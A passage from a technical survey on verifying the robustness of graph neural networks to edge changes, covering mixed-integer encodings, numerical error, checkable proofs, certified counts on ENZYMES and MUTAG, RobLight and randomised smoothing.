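Large bounds make numerical errors worse. Gurobi's default settings accept 0.00001 as a whole number, so a ReLU that should be off can have $\sigma=0.00001$. If its upper bound is 10,000, the constraint $x\le\overline{y}\sigma$ then allows an output of 0.1 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues measured second-layer intervals up to 14,692 wide with sum aggregation on Amazon, even after accounting for the budget. Tighter bounds therefore make the verdicts more reliable as well as faster to compute.

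### Checking an attack

A "non-robust" verdict is easy to check. The user reads the changed edges from the solution, rounds their variables to 0 or 1, confirms that the changes respect the budgets, and runs the trained network on the altered graph. If the predicted class changes, the attack is real even if the solver made errors.

If the class stays the same, the verdict is unsettled. It would be a mistake to record the prediction as robust, because another attack may exist. The user can exclude this one graph and let the solver continue. With $p_e=1$ if the attacker changes edge $e$, and $S$ for the set of changes in the false attack, the extra constraint is

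$$\sum_{e\in S}(1-p_e)+\sum_{e\notin S}p_e\ge 1.$$

The constraint requires at least one difference from $S$. It is safe to add because the network has just classified that graph and its prediction did not change. If this keeps happening, the cause is more likely to be an error in the encoding.

### Checking a "robust" verdict

A "robust" verdict has no such simple test. Hojny and colleagues point out that they can't know the ground truth without complete enumeration, so they have to rely on the solver's tolerances.

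For small instances, it is feasible to enumerate every graph the attacker can produce. The Cora paper in the earlier example has six edges in its two-step neighbourhood, so the attacker can produce at most 64 graphs. For a molecule with 18 atoms, allowing at most two changes gives 11,782 graphs before any local budgets are applied, and an ordinary computer can quickly run a small network on all of them. Enumeration uses neither the solver nor the encoding, so it catches errors in both. It is sensible to enumerate a sample of small instances and compare the results with the verifier's before trusting the verifier on larger ones.

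When enumeration is too slow, the user can solve the same program with another solver. Hojny and colleagues discovered the Gurobi bug this way. However, if the program is wrong, for example because a bound is too narrow, both solvers will return the same wrong answer. Comparing SCIP-MPNN running on SCIP with GNNev running on Gurobi would be a stronger test, since both the encoding and the solver differ. The two runs must allow the same graphs and use the same rival classes.

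A safety threshold protects against small errors. The solver continues until the dual bound exceeds a small positive number, such as 0.001, rather than zero. The equivalent for GNNev is to search for graphs on which a rival class comes within 0.001 of the predicted class. Predictions with a worst-case margin below the threshold then get no certificate, which is a reasonable trade-off. The threshold does not help if the solver wrongly discards a whole branch, because an attack in that branch could have a margin far below zero.

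There is also a way to obtain a reliable dual bound from an unreliable calculation, which Neumaier and Shcherbina described in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004). Take the earlier program with two edges, which minimises $6-4a-5b$ subject to $2a+3b\le 4$. Adding any non-negative multiple of $2a+3b-4$ to the margin can only lower it or leave it unchanged, since that expression is never positive. With the multiple 1.6, this gives

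$$6-4a-5b\;\ge\;6-4a-5b+1.6\,(2a+3b-4)\;=\;-0.4-0.8a-0.2b\;\ge\;-1.4.$$

The last step uses only the fact that $a$ and $b$ are at most 1. The best multiple is 5/3, which gives the exact bound of −4/3. A rounding error in the multiple makes the bound slightly weaker but not wrong. Only this short final calculation needs careful rounding. The method suits verification well because every variable in the program already has an upper and a lower bound.

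### Exact arithmetic and machine-checkable proofs

Since November 2025, SCIP has been able to solve mixed-integer linear programs without rounding error, using a mode that works with rational numbers and has no tolerances (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). The mode combines exact and floating-point calculations to save time. Users can turn it on with a single setting if their installation includes three additional software libraries.

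The mode suits networks with sum aggregation, because their programs are linear and the stored weights are already exact binary fractions. Mean aggregation would need linearised constraints in place of the product of degree and mean. The verifier must also compute the bounds exactly or round them outwards. Otherwise, the bounds could be slightly too narrow, and solving the program exactly would not correct them.

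SCIP can also write a proof of its result to a file in a format called VIPR, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced in *Verifying integer programming results* (2017). A separate program then checks every step. The checker is much simpler than the solver, so an error in it is less likely. For the example with two edges, a proof that the margin is at least 1 might contain the following steps:

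1. Assume $b=0$. Since $a\le 1$, the margin is at least $6-4=2$.
2. Assume $b=1$. The budget gives $2a\le 1$, so $a\le 1/2$. Since $a$ is a whole number, $a\le 0$, and the margin is at least $6-5=1$.
3. Since $b$ is either 0 or 1, the margin is at least 1 in every case.

To check the proof, a checker only has to combine inequalities, round bounds on integer variables and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. It can do this without information about how the solver chose the cases. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, independent proof checkers can verify the file. The proof covers branch and bound but not presolving, the stage in which the solver simplifies the mixed-integer program before the search.

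These proofs can be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) used exact SCIP to settle a case of a problem in combinatorics by splitting it into 38 subproblems. The proofs totalled 14 GB and took 1,970 seconds of processor time to check. Earlier researchers had estimated that a proof from one continuous run would exceed a terabyte, too much for the checker. The programs for most Cora nodes are far smaller, so their proofs should be manageable. For ENZYMES, where ordinary floating-point runs already reach a two-hour limit, exact proofs may be impractical at larger budgets.

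Liu and colleagues consider the possibility of such proofs an advantage of mixed-integer methods over lighter verifiers such as RobLight. GNNev doesn't yet offer this advantage because it relies on Gurobi, and floating-point solvers can't produce independently checkable proofs. SCIP-MPNN is closer, but Hojny and colleagues wrote it for SCIP 8.0.4. Proofs that cover its aggressive bounds would also take extra work, since they would have to justify every local cutting plane.

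A VIPR proof establishes a result about one program but doesn't show that the program describes the trained network. *RPX* (2026) introduces certificates for the relation between two mixed-integer programs, which could confirm that a simplified encoding is equivalent to the original one. The original encoding would still need a separate check against the network, such as enumeration on small graphs.

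### The encoded network and the deployed network

Even a perfect proof for the encoded network may not apply to the deployed network, because the deployed network also calculates with floating-point numbers. For example, $10^{17}+1-10^{17}$ is exactly 1, but a computer that works from left to right in standard double precision gets 0 because the 1 is too small to change $10^{17}$. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets 1.

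Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that someone can design a network to exploit this effect. They tested MIPVerify, an exact verifier for ordinary neural networks, with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK as the solver. In every configuration tested, all three solvers wrongly reported that no attack existed against the basic design. Agreement between solvers is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier. The same technique can hide a backdoor in an otherwise normal network, so that a certain pattern in the input makes the network behave as its designer wants. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

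An exact solver would fix the verifier's own error, but Zombori and colleagues argue that verification should target the network as the computer runs it, including the order of additions. This is particularly difficult for a graph neural network because the sum over a node's neighbours has no natural order, and software that adds the terms in parallel on a graphics processor may use a different order each time. The same graph can then produce slightly different scores on two runs.

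For a normally trained network, these differences are usually tiny, and a safety threshold on the dual bound should cover them. The user can set the threshold by running the network on the same graphs with different orders of addition and on different hardware, then choosing a value well above the largest difference in the margin.

Measuring the error on ordinary inputs isn't enough when a network comes from an untrusted source, because the designer can confine the error to inputs that the user never tests. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) concludes that a verifier offers no guarantee against malicious networks or inputs unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively. Its alternative is a quantised network, which avoids floating-point arithmetic. If such a network calculates only with whole numbers small enough to avoid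 overflow, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, and an exact solver can reproduce the network's scores precisely.

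## Certified results on ENZYMES and MUTAG

Hojny and colleagues trained a three-layer GraphSAGE network with 16 features per layer for each dataset, using 30% of the graphs (about 56 molecules in MUTAG and 180 proteins in ENZYMES). They then verified every graph, including the training graphs, at three local attack strengths ($s=2$, 3 and 4) and ten global budgets (1% to 10% of the edges). They used five solver configurations and a two-hour limit.

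A graph counts as robust if at least one configuration proved it robust and the others either did the same or timed out. The proof covers only one rival class, which is enough to establish robustness on MUTAG, which has two classes, but not on ENZYMES, which has six.

| Global budget | ENZYMES, $s=2$ | ENZYMES, $s=3$ | ENZYMES, $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 453 | 319 | 211 |
| 2% | 392 | 218 | 103 |
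| 3% | 359 | 169 | 65 |
| 4% | 346 | 141 | 46 |
| 5% | 338 | 128 | 34 |
| 6% | 334 | 120 | 29 |
| 7% | 332 | 115 | 24 |
| 8% | 332 | 116 | 22 |
| 9% | 331 | 113 | 22 |
| 10% | 332 | 115 | 21 |

Each count covers 576 to 600 of the 600 graphs, because Hojny and colleagues left out graphs on which the solvers gave conflicting or invalid answers. The omitted graphs differ by budget, which explains small rises such as the one from 113 to 115. They left out more on MUTAG, so the next table also gives the number of molecules compared.

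| Global budget | MUTAG, $s=2$ | MUTAG, $s=3$ | MUTAG, $s=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 of 124 | 43 of 178 | 42 of 178 |
| 2% | 16 of 141 | 22 of 183 | 20 of 182 |
| 3% | 3 of 180 | 2 of 185 | 1 of 186 |
| 4% | 1 of 174 | 1 of 185 | 1 of 187 |
| 5% to 10% | 0 of 158–167 | 0 of 181–186 | 0 of 183–186 |

### How many ENZYMES graphs could be robust

The robust counts are lower limits, since graphs that timed out or were left out may also be robust. Subtracting the number of graphs with a known attack from 600 gives an upper limit. This number should include attacks found at smaller global budgets, since larger budgets also permit them. At $s=4$, for example, Gurobi with static bounds found attacks on 527 graphs at a 5% budget but on only 488 at 10%. At least 527 graphs are therefore non-robust at 10%, and at most 73 can be robust.

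| | Robust at 1% | Robust at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $s=2$ | 453 to 457 | 332 to 340 |
| $s=3$ | 319 to 360 | 115 to 151 |
| $s=4$ | 211 to 318 | 21 to 73 |

The ranges are valid if the verdicts are correct and the same network was used for every budget. They are narrow at $s=2$, but at $s=4$ and a 1% budget the robust share could be between 35% and 53%.

In these results, the local attack strength matters more than the global budget. With a global budget of 10% of the edges, raising $s$ from 2 to 4 makes at least 259 robust graphs non-robust. Raising the global budget from 1% to 10% at $s=2$ makes at most 125 robust graphs non-robust. At the 10% budget, the network is robust on at least 55% of the graphs when $s=2$, but on at most 12% when $s=4$.

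### Why the counts level off at s = 2

At $s=2$, the ENZYMES count hardly changes after 5%, most likely because the local budgets limit how many links the attacker can change. For example, if one node in a protein graph has six neighbours, two have five and the rest have four or fewer, the attacker can change at most two links at once, so the verdict is the same whether the global budget is 2 links or 13.

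The other two columns fit this explanation. A larger $s$ lets the attacker use more of the global budget, so the count should keep falling up to a larger budget. When the global budget rises from 5% to 10%, the count falls by 2% at $s=2$, by 10% at $s=3$ and by 38% at $s=4$, although time-outs make the last figure unreliable.

Some graphs may be robust only because no link can change. At $s=2$ this happens when one node has at least two more neighbours than any other node. Hojny and colleagues don't report how many graphs are like this, though they could be counted from the node degrees. They can't be all 332, because SCIP with basic bounds timed out on seven of the robust graphs at a 10% budget, and a program with every edge fixed would take almost no time to solve. Without the count, it's unclear how much of the 55% is due to the network and how much to the budgets.

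### Why almost no MUTAG molecule is robust

At $s=3$, Gurobi with static bounds found an attack on every MUTAG molecule in the comparison at each budget from 5% upwards, so the zeros for MUTAG are not the result of time-outs. The comparison left out at most seven molecules.

Much of the decline between 1% and 5% may come from rounding the budget to a whole number of changes. If each bond counts twice, as the earlier analysis of the budgets suggests, a 1% budget allows only one change in nearly every molecule. The attacker gets a second change in molecules with more than 25 bonds at 2%, more than 16 at 3%, more than 12 at 4% and more than 10 at 5%.

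The robust counts at $s=3$ fall correspondingly, from 43 to 22, 2, 1 and 0. This is what one would expect if every molecule became non-robust once its budget allowed two changes. That explanation is a guess, because the published totals don't show which molecules are robust at which budget, but it would be easy to check from the individual verdicts. If it is right, the MUTAG results amount to one finding, that about a quarter of the molecules withstand any one permitted bond change and practically none withstand two.

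The same $s$ can be a much stronger attack on MUTAG than on ENZYMES. In a MUTAG molecule whose best-connected atoms have three neighbours, $s=2$ gives a local budget to every atom except those at the ends of chains. In an ENZYMES protein graph with a few well-connected nodes, it may give one to only a few nodes. So although 453 ENZYMES graphs are robust at $s=2$ and a 1% budget, this doesn't show that the ENZYMES network is more robust than the MUTAG network.

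### A contradiction between s = 2 and s = 3

At a 1% global budget, 24 MUTAG molecules are robust at $s=2$ and 43 at $s=3$. These can't both be the full counts for a single network. Raising $s$ only increases the local budgets, so the attacker can still make every change that was possible at $s=2$. Any molecule that is robust at $s=3$ must therefore also be robust at $s=2$, where the count should be at least 43.

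The missing robust molecules are probably among those left out of the comparison. At $s=2$ and a 1% budget, Hojny and colleagues left out 64 of the 188 molecules because of the Gurobi bug and its workaround. At $s=3$ they left out only ten. If the same network produced both columns, at least 19 of the 64 (30%) are robust, compared with 19% of the molecules kept, so the exclusions lowered the robust share. The same problem appears on a smaller scale at the 2% budget, where 16 molecules are robust at $s=2$ and 22 at $s=3$, so at least 6 of the 47 left out at $s=2$ must be robust.

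Combining the two columns gives a better estimate than the published count. At $s=2$ and 1%, the solvers found attacks on 100 molecules, so at most 88 are robust. The result at $s=3$ implies that at least 43 are. The true share of robust molecules is therefore between 23% and 47%, while the published figures suggest 19%.

The contradiction would also disappear if Hojny and colleagues had trained a separate network for each value of $s$, but this seems less likely. They describe training one network for graph classification, and the counts at $s=3$ and $s=4$ are almost identical (43 and 42, 22 and 20, 2 and 1, 1 and 1). Two separately trained networks would probably differ more. Running both values of $s$ on one saved network would settle the question.

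### Counts for deletions only

Liu and colleagues verified networks with 32 features per layer on the same two datasets, allowing only deletions. GNNev had 300 seconds per graph and tested one rival class, as in their comparison with SCIP-MPNN. The following counts are for GNNev alone, and each is the number of graphs it solved minus the number it found robust.

| Deletions allowed | ENZYMES robust | ENZYMES non-robust | ENZYMES time-out | MUTAG robust | MUTAG non-robust | MUTAG time-out |
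|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 582 | 18 | 0 | 6 | 182 | 0 |
| 2 | 399 | 96 | 105 | 6 | 179 | 3 |
| 5 | 43 | 109 | 448 | 4 | 144 | 40 |
| 10 | 9 | 201 | 390 | 0 | 136 | 52 |
| 50 | 2 | 542 | 56 | 0 | 136 | 52 |

Between two and five deletions, the number of ENZYMES graphs that GNNev certifies as robust drops from 399 to 43. Nearly all of the drop comes from graphs that GNNev could no longer decide, so it mostly reflects the solver's speed. GNNev found attacks on only 13 more graphs at five deletions than at two. At five deletions, the true number of robust graphs could be anywhere from 43 to 491, or from 7% to 82% of the dataset.

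This is even clearer on MUTAG, where the number of molecules found to be non-robust falls from 182 to 136 as the budget grows. The true number can't fall, because an attacker who may delete fifty edges can also delete just one. At least 46 of the 52 molecules that timed out at the two largest budgets already had a known attack at a smaller budget. Carrying those attacks over leaves at most six molecules in doubt at any budget. A user who wants results for several budgets should therefore start with the smallest and skip every graph that already has an attack.

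ENZYMES is hardest at medium budgets, as the run times showed. One reason is that the number of graphs a proof must rule out grows very fast with the budget. For an average graph with 124 directed edges and no local budgets, a budget of two deletions allows 7,751 graphs, five allows about 235 million, and ten allows about 180 trillion.

Very large budgets are easier because successful attacks become common. Fifty deletions remove two fifths of the edges in an average protein graph, and the classifier probably assigns many of the remaining graphs to the rival class.

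With fifty deletions allowed, GNNev solved 544 of the 600 graphs, but it found attacks on 542 of them. It certified only the other two, in an average of 0.03 seconds each, so they are probably tiny and have very few edges. The number of graphs solved measures the verifier's performance and can be high even when the network is fragile.

MUTAG doesn't become easier again at fifty deletions. The average molecule has only about 40 directed edges, so for most molecules the attacker can delete every edge unless the local budgets prevent it. With no edges left, the network processes each atom separately and adds up the results, so its scores depend only on how many atoms of each element the molecule contains. A certificate at this budget would mean that the prediction stays the same whichever edges the attacker removes, and GNNev found no molecule for which this holds.

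The number of time-outs also depends on the method. According to *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, RobLight settled 596 of the 600 ENZYMES graphs with sum aggregation, 599 with max and 587 with mean, all at a global budget of two and a local budget of one. These figures aren't directly comparable with GNNev's 495 at two deletions, because the budgets differ, but they suggest that many of the time-outs at small budgets are avoidable.

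The share of graphs found robust is higher in GNNev's experiments than in SCIP-MPNN's on ENZYMES, but lower on MUTAG. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with GNNev, 97% of ENZYMES graphs but only 3% of MUTAG molecules are robust when one deletion is allowed. In Hojny and colleagues' experiments with SCIP-MPNN, 35% to 53% of ENZYMES graphs and about 23% of MUTAG molecules are robust at $s=4$ and a 1% budget. The two papers use different networks, training and permitted changes, so these shares are not properties of the datasets.

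### Whether the SCIP-MPNN results include additions

As mentioned earlier, the two groups disagree about whether SCIP-MPNN considers added edges as well as deleted ones.

Judging by the published counts, SCIP-MPNN must have tried only deletions in Liu and colleagues' comparison. With one change allowed, it found attacks on 16 ENZYMES graphs, while GNNev found attacks on 18 using only deletions. An average ENZYMES graph has about 62 links and more than 460 pairs of nodes without a link, so SCIP-MPNN would almost certainly have found attacks on many more graphs if it had also tried additions.

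That doesn't show what happened in the original experiments, which may have used other settings or another version of the code. The solving times for MUTAG suggest that the original programs were large enough to include additions. When Hojny and colleagues computed bounds by linear programming, each linear program took an average of 3.57 seconds. A typical molecule needs about 1,300 product variables if only existing bonds can change, and almost 10,000 if bonds can be added or removed between any pair of atoms. That time seems long for the smaller program. This is weak evidence, because the code may create variables for missing edges even when it forbids additions.

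The original graph results probably cover additions, since the paper includes them in its definitions, bounds and description of the experiments. If the results cover only deletions, every non-robust verdict is still correct, because an attack that succeeds using only deletions also succeeds when additions are allowed.

### Attacks that don't correspond to molecules

Edge changes in MUTAG easily produce invalid structures. GNNev's printed definition counts the two directions of a bond as separate edges, so an attack with the smallest budget, one, can remove only one direction. One atom then still receives its neighbour's vector but no longer sends its own, and no molecule has such a graph. If GNNev follows that definition, all 182 attacks it found at that budget produce invalid structures.

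SCIP-MPNN's definition requires symmetric graphs, which rules out half bonds but not other impossible structures, such as a carbon atom with five neighbours. Deleting a whole bond is less of a problem chemically, because MUTAG's graphs leave out hydrogen atoms and one can often assume that hydrogen takes the place of the missing bond. The result may be a real substance, but it can be very different from the original, since the deletion may open a ring or split the molecule in two.

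In some of these cases the network should change its prediction. The compounds in MUTAG carry nitro groups, which are a known cause of mutagenicity. One deletion can cut a nitro group off from the rest of the molecule, and $s=2$ already permits this if no atom has more than three neighbours. A network that has learned this chemistry could well switch from "mutagenic" to "not mutagenic" after the deletion, and the verifier would then report the molecule as non-robust. The low robust counts on MUTAG may therefore be partly due to sensible changes in prediction. Finding out how much would require inspecting the attacks, which SCIP-MPNN and GNNev both return.

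In ENZYMES, a link joins two stretches of a protein that are next to each other along the chain or close together in space. Nobody can change one link without affecting the rest of the protein. However, some links may be uncertain because the distance is hard to measure or close to a cut-off. A fragile edge set of only those pairs would describe a realistic problem. It would also be much smaller than the set of all links, so more graphs should be solvable.

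Liu and colleagues also tested edge additions, sampling three missing edges into each node of the graph datasets. An average MUTAG atom has about 15 possible new neighbours and an average ENZYMES node about 28, so the samples cover roughly a fifth of the possible additions on MUTAG and a tenth on ENZYMES, much more than on a citation network.

### The small number of graphs

Both datasets are small enough for single graphs to affect the results. Liu and colleagues used 80% of the graphs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. On MUTAG, their test accuracy is 88.89% (16 of 18 graphs) with sum and mean aggregation and 77.78% (14 of 18) with max aggregation, a difference of two molecules. On ENZYMES, accuracies of 68.33% and 71.67% correspond to 41 and 43 of 60 graphs classified correctly.

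With so few test graphs, the true accuracy is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 97% for 16 out of 18, and about 56% to 79% for 41 out of 60. About two thirds of the MUTAG compounds are mutagenic, so a network that labelled every compound mutagenic would be perfectly robust and score about 66%, just below the bottom of the first interval. Hojny and colleagues report no accuracy for their networks, so readers can't judge whether the networks' robust predictions are mostly correct.

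The 12.7% false positives that Liu and colleagues report for mean aggregation on MUTAG are probably 8 of the 63 non-mutagenic compounds, since 8/63 is 12.7%. With so few compounds, one more or one fewer false positive would change the figure by 1.6 percentage points.

Both groups verified every graph, including those used for training, which make up 30% of the total in Hojny and colleagues' experiments and 80% in Liu and colleagues'. Networks usually have larger margins on graphs they were trained on, which makes those predictions harder to change. The robust share may therefore be lower among unseen graphs than in the published counts, but neither paper reports results for training and unseen graphs separately.

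Verifying only held-out graphs would avoid this problem but would leave just 18 molecules from a single split of MUTAG. Cross-validation is a better option. The experimenter divides the dataset into ten parts, trains ten networks on different sets of nine parts, and verifies each network on the remaining part. Each of the 188 molecules is then checked as an unseen input, and the spread in the robust share across the ten networks gives some idea of how much it depends on the training run. The solving time is about the same as in the published experiments, because the number of verification problems doesn't change.

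## Choosing between exact, relaxed and probabilistic certificates

RobLight now gives exact answers about robustness to edge changes faster than mixed-integer programming does. It solves many cases on which SCIP-MPNN and GNNev time out. Other methods can handle larger graphs or other architectures, but their certificates are either inexact or apply to a modified classifier.

### How RobLight searches

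RobLight starts with every pair in the fragile edge set $F$ undecided, and at each step it runs two quick tests on the partly decided graph.

1. It gives every undecided edge its original value and runs the network. If the prediction has changed, this graph is an attack and the verdict is non-robust.
2. It computes an interval for each class score that holds however the undecided edges turn out. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least the highest possible score of every rival, this part of the search contains no attack.

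If neither test is conclusive, RobLight picks an undecided edge and considers both changing it, which uses one unit of budget, and keeping it. Once the budget is used up, only one graph remains, and running the network on it gives the answer. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* prints the comparison in the second test the wrong way round, so a reimplementation needs to reverse it.

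Suppose the predicted class's score is the sum of three neighbours' values, which are 3, 2 and −1. The rival class always scores 0.5, and the attacker may delete one edge. With all three edges undecided, the lower bound on the predicted class's score is −1, so the tests are inconclusive. RobLight first considers deleting the edge that carries 3, which uses up the budget and leaves a score of 1. It then considers keeping that edge, which gives a score of at least 3 − 1 = 2. The score exceeds 0.5 in both cases, so the prediction is robust.

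RobLight uses branch and bound with intervals in place of linear programs. The intervals are looser, but each step is fast. On Cora, with sum aggregation and a budget of 10, a step took about 5 microseconds on average. RobLight averaged 0.002 seconds per node, compared with 5.1 seconds without its optimisations. These averages cover only the nodes that every tested version of RobLight could solve. Much of the gain came from reusing earlier calculations and choosing edges close to the target first. Bounds that use the budget, which help the mixed-integer tools so much, made almost no difference.

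The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of fragile edges. At the average growth rate measured on Cora, 20 deletable edges would take about 70 steps and 60 would take about 200,000.

### RobLight against the mixed-integer tools

The table gives the number of problems each tool solved and its average time on the solved problems. The Cora and CiteSeer networks have four layers, and the attacker may delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges. On MUTAG and ENZYMES, the attacker may also add edges.

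| | Problems | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum, one rival | 10,832 | 10,812 (0.36 s) | 7,509 (27 s) | 8,912 (54 s) |
| CiteSeer, sum, one rival | 13,248 | 13,222 (0.13 s) | 12,193 (15 s) | 12,935 (13 s) |
| Cora, max, all rivals | 10,832 | 10,813 (0.36 s) | 7,092 (94 s) | not supported |
| Cora, mean, all rivals | 10,832 | 10,832 (0.11 s) | 7,473 (24 s) | not supported |
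| MUTAG, sum, one rival | 1,128 | 1,128 (0.14 s) | not tested | 478 (129 s) |
| ENZYMES, sum, one rival | 3,600 | 3,385 (16 s) | not tested | 672 (114 s) |

The averages leave out time-outs, which makes the slower tools look faster than they are. SCIP-MPNN ran with SCIP instead of the faster Gurobi because of the Gurobi bug that Hojny and colleagues had reported. Gurobi would have narrowed the gap, but probably not enough to eliminate the 150-fold difference on Cora.

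Hojny and colleagues state that SCIP-MPNN supports edge additions for graph classification, and the RobLight paper agrees. The GNNev paper denies this, although Chia-Hsuan Lu co-wrote both the GNNev and RobLight papers.

RobLight's results also show how much the single-rival shortcut overstates robustness. With sum aggregation on Cora, 9,132 problems are robust against one rival and 6,824 against all six, so about a quarter of the single-rival certificates don't pass the full test. On ENZYMES, the number of robust problems falls from 559 to 160. Even if all 44 undecided problems in the full test were robust, more than 60% of the single-rival certificates would fail.

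RobLight can also compute the largest number of deletions that a prediction withstands. For the four-layer sum network on Cora, 1,447 of the 2,708 papers keep their predicted topic whichever edges the attacker deletes, while a single deletion can change it for 580. Most of the others fail at two, three or four deletions, and only 17 timed out after 600 seconds. This supports the earlier suspicion that the words alone determine the prediction for many papers. A single robust share at a budget of 10 does not show that some predictions withstand any number of deletions while one or two deletions can flip others.

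### When a mixed-integer program is still worth using

Liu and colleagues concede that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but object that it handles only structural perturbations and can't produce a checkable proof. The restriction to structure is a real limitation, because RobLight branches on yes-or-no decisions and a feature that can take any value in an interval has no finite list of cases, whereas GNNev can treat edges and continuous features in one program. If only the features change, a verifier for ordinary ReLU networks, such as Marabou, is the more obvious choice.

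RobLight's lack of proofs is a weaker objection, since GNNev doesn't produce them either. RobLight could in principle write its splits to a file, and a small separate program could recompute the intervals with careful rounding and confirm that the splits cover every case. Mixed-integer programming has an advantage here because exact SCIP can already write such proofs.

A mixed-integer program also lets a user add any linear constraint, such as limiting the bonds per atom or tying all the links that one review creates to a single variable, without writing a new search algorithm. The solver can also run to the end and return the worst margin, whereas RobLight returns only yes or no. For plain edge changes to a GraphSAGE network, it makes sense to try RobLight first and keep the mixed-integer program for cases that need one of these features.

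Neither approach scales far. The RobLight paper knows of no tool that reports exact results beyond four layers with 32 features each.

### Why no exact method is always fast

The main text of the RobLight paper calls the robustness problem NP-complete, but its appendix proves that the problem is coNP-complete. This means that a non-robust verdict has a short proof, namely the attack. Nobody knows a type of proof for robust verdicts that is always short, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

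The appendix shows that verification is hard by turning subset sum, a known hard problem, into a verification problem. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, the graph has one node to classify, with four neighbours whose features are 3, 5, 6 and −8. A two-layer network adds the neighbours' features and changes its prediction only if the sum is zero. The attacker may delete up to three of the four edges. Deleting the edge from 6 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, so an attack exists because 3 and 5 add up to 8. A verifier that was fast on every such graph would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

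With sum or mean aggregation, the same small network works for every instance, and only the graph changes. Keeping the network small therefore doesn't guarantee a fast answer. RobLight's speed on Cora reflects typical citation graphs, and a different dataset could be much harder.

### Exact answers for PageRank-based networks

A different architecture can make the problem easier. Bojchevski and Günnemann certify networks that first compute class scores for each node from only its own features, then average these scores over the graph using weights from personalised PageRank. A random walker starts at the target node, follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to the target. Each node's weight is the share of time the walker spends there.

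The margin is then the negative of the walker's average reward, where the reward at each node is the rival class's score minus the predicted class's score. An attacker wants to rearrange the edges to maximize this average reward. For each node $j$, the algorithm computes the expected reward $x_j$ that a walker collects from $j$ until the next jump. An edge from $i$ to $j$ helps the attacker if $x_j$ is above the average over $i$'s current neighbours. If those neighbours have the values 4 and 1, the average is 2.5. Adding an edge to a node with value 6 then scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and deleting the edge to the node with value 1 scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The algorithm makes the highest-scoring changes that each local budget allows, recomputes the values and repeats until nothing changes.

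With only local budgets, this gives the exact worst case in polynomial time, even when the attacker can add edges. The best attack doesn't depend on the target node, so one run for each pair of classes covers every node. Cora has seven classes, so it needs at most 49 runs, compared with 16,248 if each node and rival class had a separate program.

A global budget makes the problem NP-hard again, so in that case Bojchevski and Günnemann compute only a lower bound on the margin. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* extends their method to attacks in which adding an edge and deleting one have different costs. Neither method applies to GraphSAGE, whose layers mix the graph with nonlinear functions. Someone who expects attackers to add edges and has not yet chosen an architecture should therefore consider a PageRank-based network.

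### Enclosing all possible outputs

Relaxed certificates for existing networks usually compute a region that contains every possible output. The prediction is robust if no output in the region gives another class a higher score. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the region also contains outputs that the network can't produce.

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, do this for graph convolutional networks with degree normalisation and any elementwise activation function. They give each uncertain edge a weight between 0 and 1 and represent the network's values with polynomial zonotopes, which are sets defined by polynomials in bounded variables. Each edge keeps the same variable in every layer, so the method tracks dependencies that plain intervals lose. It approximates the activation functions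 and the inverse square roots in the normalisation, and enlarges the set by the largest possible error each time. Features and edges can be uncertain at the same time.

The method has no budget limiting how many edges an attacker can change, so its certificate covers every subset of the uncertain edges. With 20 uncertain edges, that means more than a million graphs, even if the attacker can change only two edges. An alternative is to run the method once for each of the 190 pairs of uncertain edges, treating all other edges as fixed. Together, these runs cover every attack with at most two changes.

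The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of uncertain edges, $h$, but exponentially with the number of message-passing steps, $k$. The size of the description can grow with $h^{3k}$, so doubling $h$ can multiply it by 64 with two steps and by 512 with three. Ladner and colleagues can simplify the description during the computation, but this makes the region larger.

Their method is part of a tool called CORA (unrelated to the dataset). *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* compares CORA with GNNV on feature changes with fixed edges. When each ENZYMES feature could change by up to 0.005, GNNV certified 45 of 81 graphs at 8 seconds each, and CORA certified 37 at 0.16 seconds each. GNNV certified more graphs but took longer because it solves linear programs to bound the ReLUs. When each feature could change by up to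 0.02, neither tool certified any graphs.

The comparison may also favour GNNV because of how it models perturbations. As described in the paper, it uses one variable per feature for the whole graph, so a feature has to shift in a coordinated way at every node. The certificate would not cover an attacker who raises the feature at one node and lowers it at another. The code may differ from this description, so users should check it before relying on the results.

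### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for any network, however deep, because it uses only the network's outputs. It creates many random copies of the input graph, runs the network on each and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this vote, which is called the smoothed classifier. The original network may still change its prediction after a single edge change, so the user has to deploy the smoothed classifier for the certificate to hold.

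A simple version deletes each edge independently with probability $p$. Let $P$ be the probability that the network returns class $c$ on a random copy, and suppose an attacker deletes $r$ edges. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions would have removed those same edges anyway, and in that case the random copies look the same with or without the attack. In the worst case, all the copies that don't return $c$ belong to this shared part. The probability of class $c$ after the attack is therefore at least

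$$1-\frac{1-P}{p^{\,r}},$$

and $c$ still wins if this exceeds one half. With $p=0.6$, $P$ must be above 0.70 to certify one deletion, 0.82 for two and 0.96 for five. A higher $p$ certifies more deletions from the same $P$, but it leaves the network with less of the graph, which usually costs accuracy.

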